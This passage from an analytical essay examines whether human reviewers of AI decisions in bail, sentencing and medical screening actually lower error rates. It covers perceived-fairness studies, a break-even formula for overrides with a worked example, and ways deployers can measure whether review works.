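One reason to keep reviewers is that they can consider facts the system lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo, but note that judges also see things that may mislead them, such as a defendant's demeanour. This argument holds only if reviewers use the extra facts well. In the study of bail judges who could override an algorithm, only about 10% did better than the algorithm would have.

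A reviewer also provides accountability, because an identifiable person has to give reasons and answer for the decision. This has value even if the reviewer corrects few errors. But holding an official responsible for errors they had no time to find is unfair and would produce the shift of blame that Green describes.

The right to be heard is a stronger reason. An applicant who contests a decision can supply facts the AI never had and point to the mistake. In the two withdrawn federal rulings, the parties found the false material. This argument supports having a capable person to hear complaints, but not necessarily one who checks every output. Hearing complaints also doesn't correct errors that nobody notices or has a reason to contest.

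### Whether a reviewer makes a procedure seem fair

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, provide evidence relevant to Green's second criticism. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation and then made the final decision.

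People see machine judges as less fair than human judges. Giving a human the final say closed this gap, even when the human did very little checking. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process seem legitimate.

The experiments measured how fair the procedures seemed, not how accurate they were. They support the part of Green's argument about appearances, but can't show that governments adopt worse tools as a result. They also suggest that public confidence is a poor guide to whether reviewers are doing anything, since minimal checking was enough to gain it.

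*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Black participants in a 2025 study by Anna Fine and colleagues rated AI-assisted judging as more legitimate than White and Hispanic participants did. This gives a different impression of how views vary by race than Chen and colleagues' result, but both can be true, because Fine and colleagues compared how different groups rated AI-assisted judging, while Chen and colleagues compared it with human judging.

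### How review changes the error rate

Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the rate of false overrides, as a share of correct outputs. After review, the error rate is

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

The first term is the errors that the reviewer leaves in place, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of correct ones. In 10,000 cases, the results for two different AI systems would be:

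| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 300 | 60 |
| Errors the reviewer leaves | 200 | 40 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 190 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 390 (3.9%) | 238 (2.4%) |

The same reviewer lowers the first system's error rate but more than doubles the second's. When an AI is more accurate, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct outputs to wrongly change.

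Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add, so *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The break-even value of *f* is therefore

$$f^* = \frac{ed}{1-e}$$

If a reviewer catches 60% of errors, review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer spoils less than about 3.2% of the first system's correct outputs, or 0.6% of the second's. A reviewer who caught every error but spoiled 2% of the second system's correct outputs would correct 100 errors and add 198 new ones.

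For the dermatologists who used CORA, the break-even value of *f* was 4.8%, given CORA's error rate and the doctors' detection rate. Their actual *f* was 10.4% (67 of 644), so they did worse than CORA alone, though still better than they had without it.

The formula compares review with letting the AI's output take effect unchecked. A hospital whose alternative is a doctor working alone should instead compare the result with that doctor's error rate. The formula also assumes that a case is either right or wrong after review, and it leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time.

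It also treats all errors as equally harmful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time but misses everyone who reoffends. Suppose an AI's errors are mostly missed bleeds and the reviewer's are mostly unnecessary second scans. If an AI error does *k* times as much harm as an error the reviewer adds, the break-even value of *f* is *k* times as high. For the AI that is wrong 1% of the time, review is then worthwhile if *k* is more than 3.3 (198 added errors divided by 60 corrected ones).

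### When errors are rare

The table also assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of errors from both systems, which is probably too optimistic. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). The mammogram comparison fits this pattern, since radiologists missed about twice as large a share of cancers in real screening, where cancers were rarer, as in the experiment. The two settings also differed in other ways, and the radiologists were looking for cancers, not AI errors, so it is an inference that reviewers of AI output would behave similarly.

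A detection rate can fall even when reviewers are careful. The radiologists in real screening also raised far fewer false alarms, so they had become less ready to report cancer. A reviewer should likewise demand stronger evidence before overriding an AI that is rarely wrong. If correct outputs are 99 times as common as wrong ones, overriding an output reduces errors on average only if the evidence is more than 99 times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right.

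According to signal detection theory, even a discerning reviewer can only slightly lower the error rate of an AI that is rarely wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs has a *d′*, or discernment, of about 2.3, much higher than the 1.1 of the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer with this discernment and the best possible threshold for overriding the AI would correct only about 20% of its errors and spoil about 0.08% of its correct outputs. The error rate would fall from 1% to 0.88%. A larger reduction would require greater discernment, perhaps from more time or from information that the AI lacks.

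A reviewer who has stopped checking the output also makes few overrides. The error rate then stays at 1%, which is lower than the 2.4% in the table, but the deployer still pays for the review and may trust the output more because it thinks someone is checking it.

### What a deployer would have to measure

The number of overrides therefore can't show whether review works. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with risk scores in about 10% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how often they would be right to do so.

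A deployer can learn more by having independent experts work out the right answer in a random sample of overrides, without knowing which answer came from the AI. Review lowers the error rate if the reviewer was right and the AI wrong more often than the reverse. In the table, the reviewer is right in 61% of overrides of the less accurate AI (300 of 490) and 23% of overrides of the more accurate one (60 of 258). For either AI, a sample of 100 overrides would usually show whether the reviewer is right more than half the time, and the deployer would not need to know the AI's error rate or the reviewer's detection rate.

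Overrides don't show how many errors the reviewer missed, so the deployer must also check outputs that the reviewer accepted. This takes much more work when errors are rare. With the more accurate AI, a sample of 1,000 accepted outputs would contain only about four errors, so the deployer could say only that the true error rate was probably between 0.1% and 1%. Planted errors give a quicker estimate of the detection rate, if they resemble real ones.

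The deployer could test whether AI with a reviewer does better than the reviewer alone by randomly withholding the AI's output in some cases, as the Wisconsin bail trial did. Article 22 would often rule out a third group in which the AI decided alone, but the deployer can record what the AI would have decided and compare that with the right answer. It would have to repeat the measurements after a major update, because a reviewer who improved the old version's results might worsen the new version's.

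The right answer may also not be known for a long time. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed might be found only at the patient's next screening, a year or more later. By then, a hospital that had deleted its logs after the six-month minimum could not check what the AI had reported.
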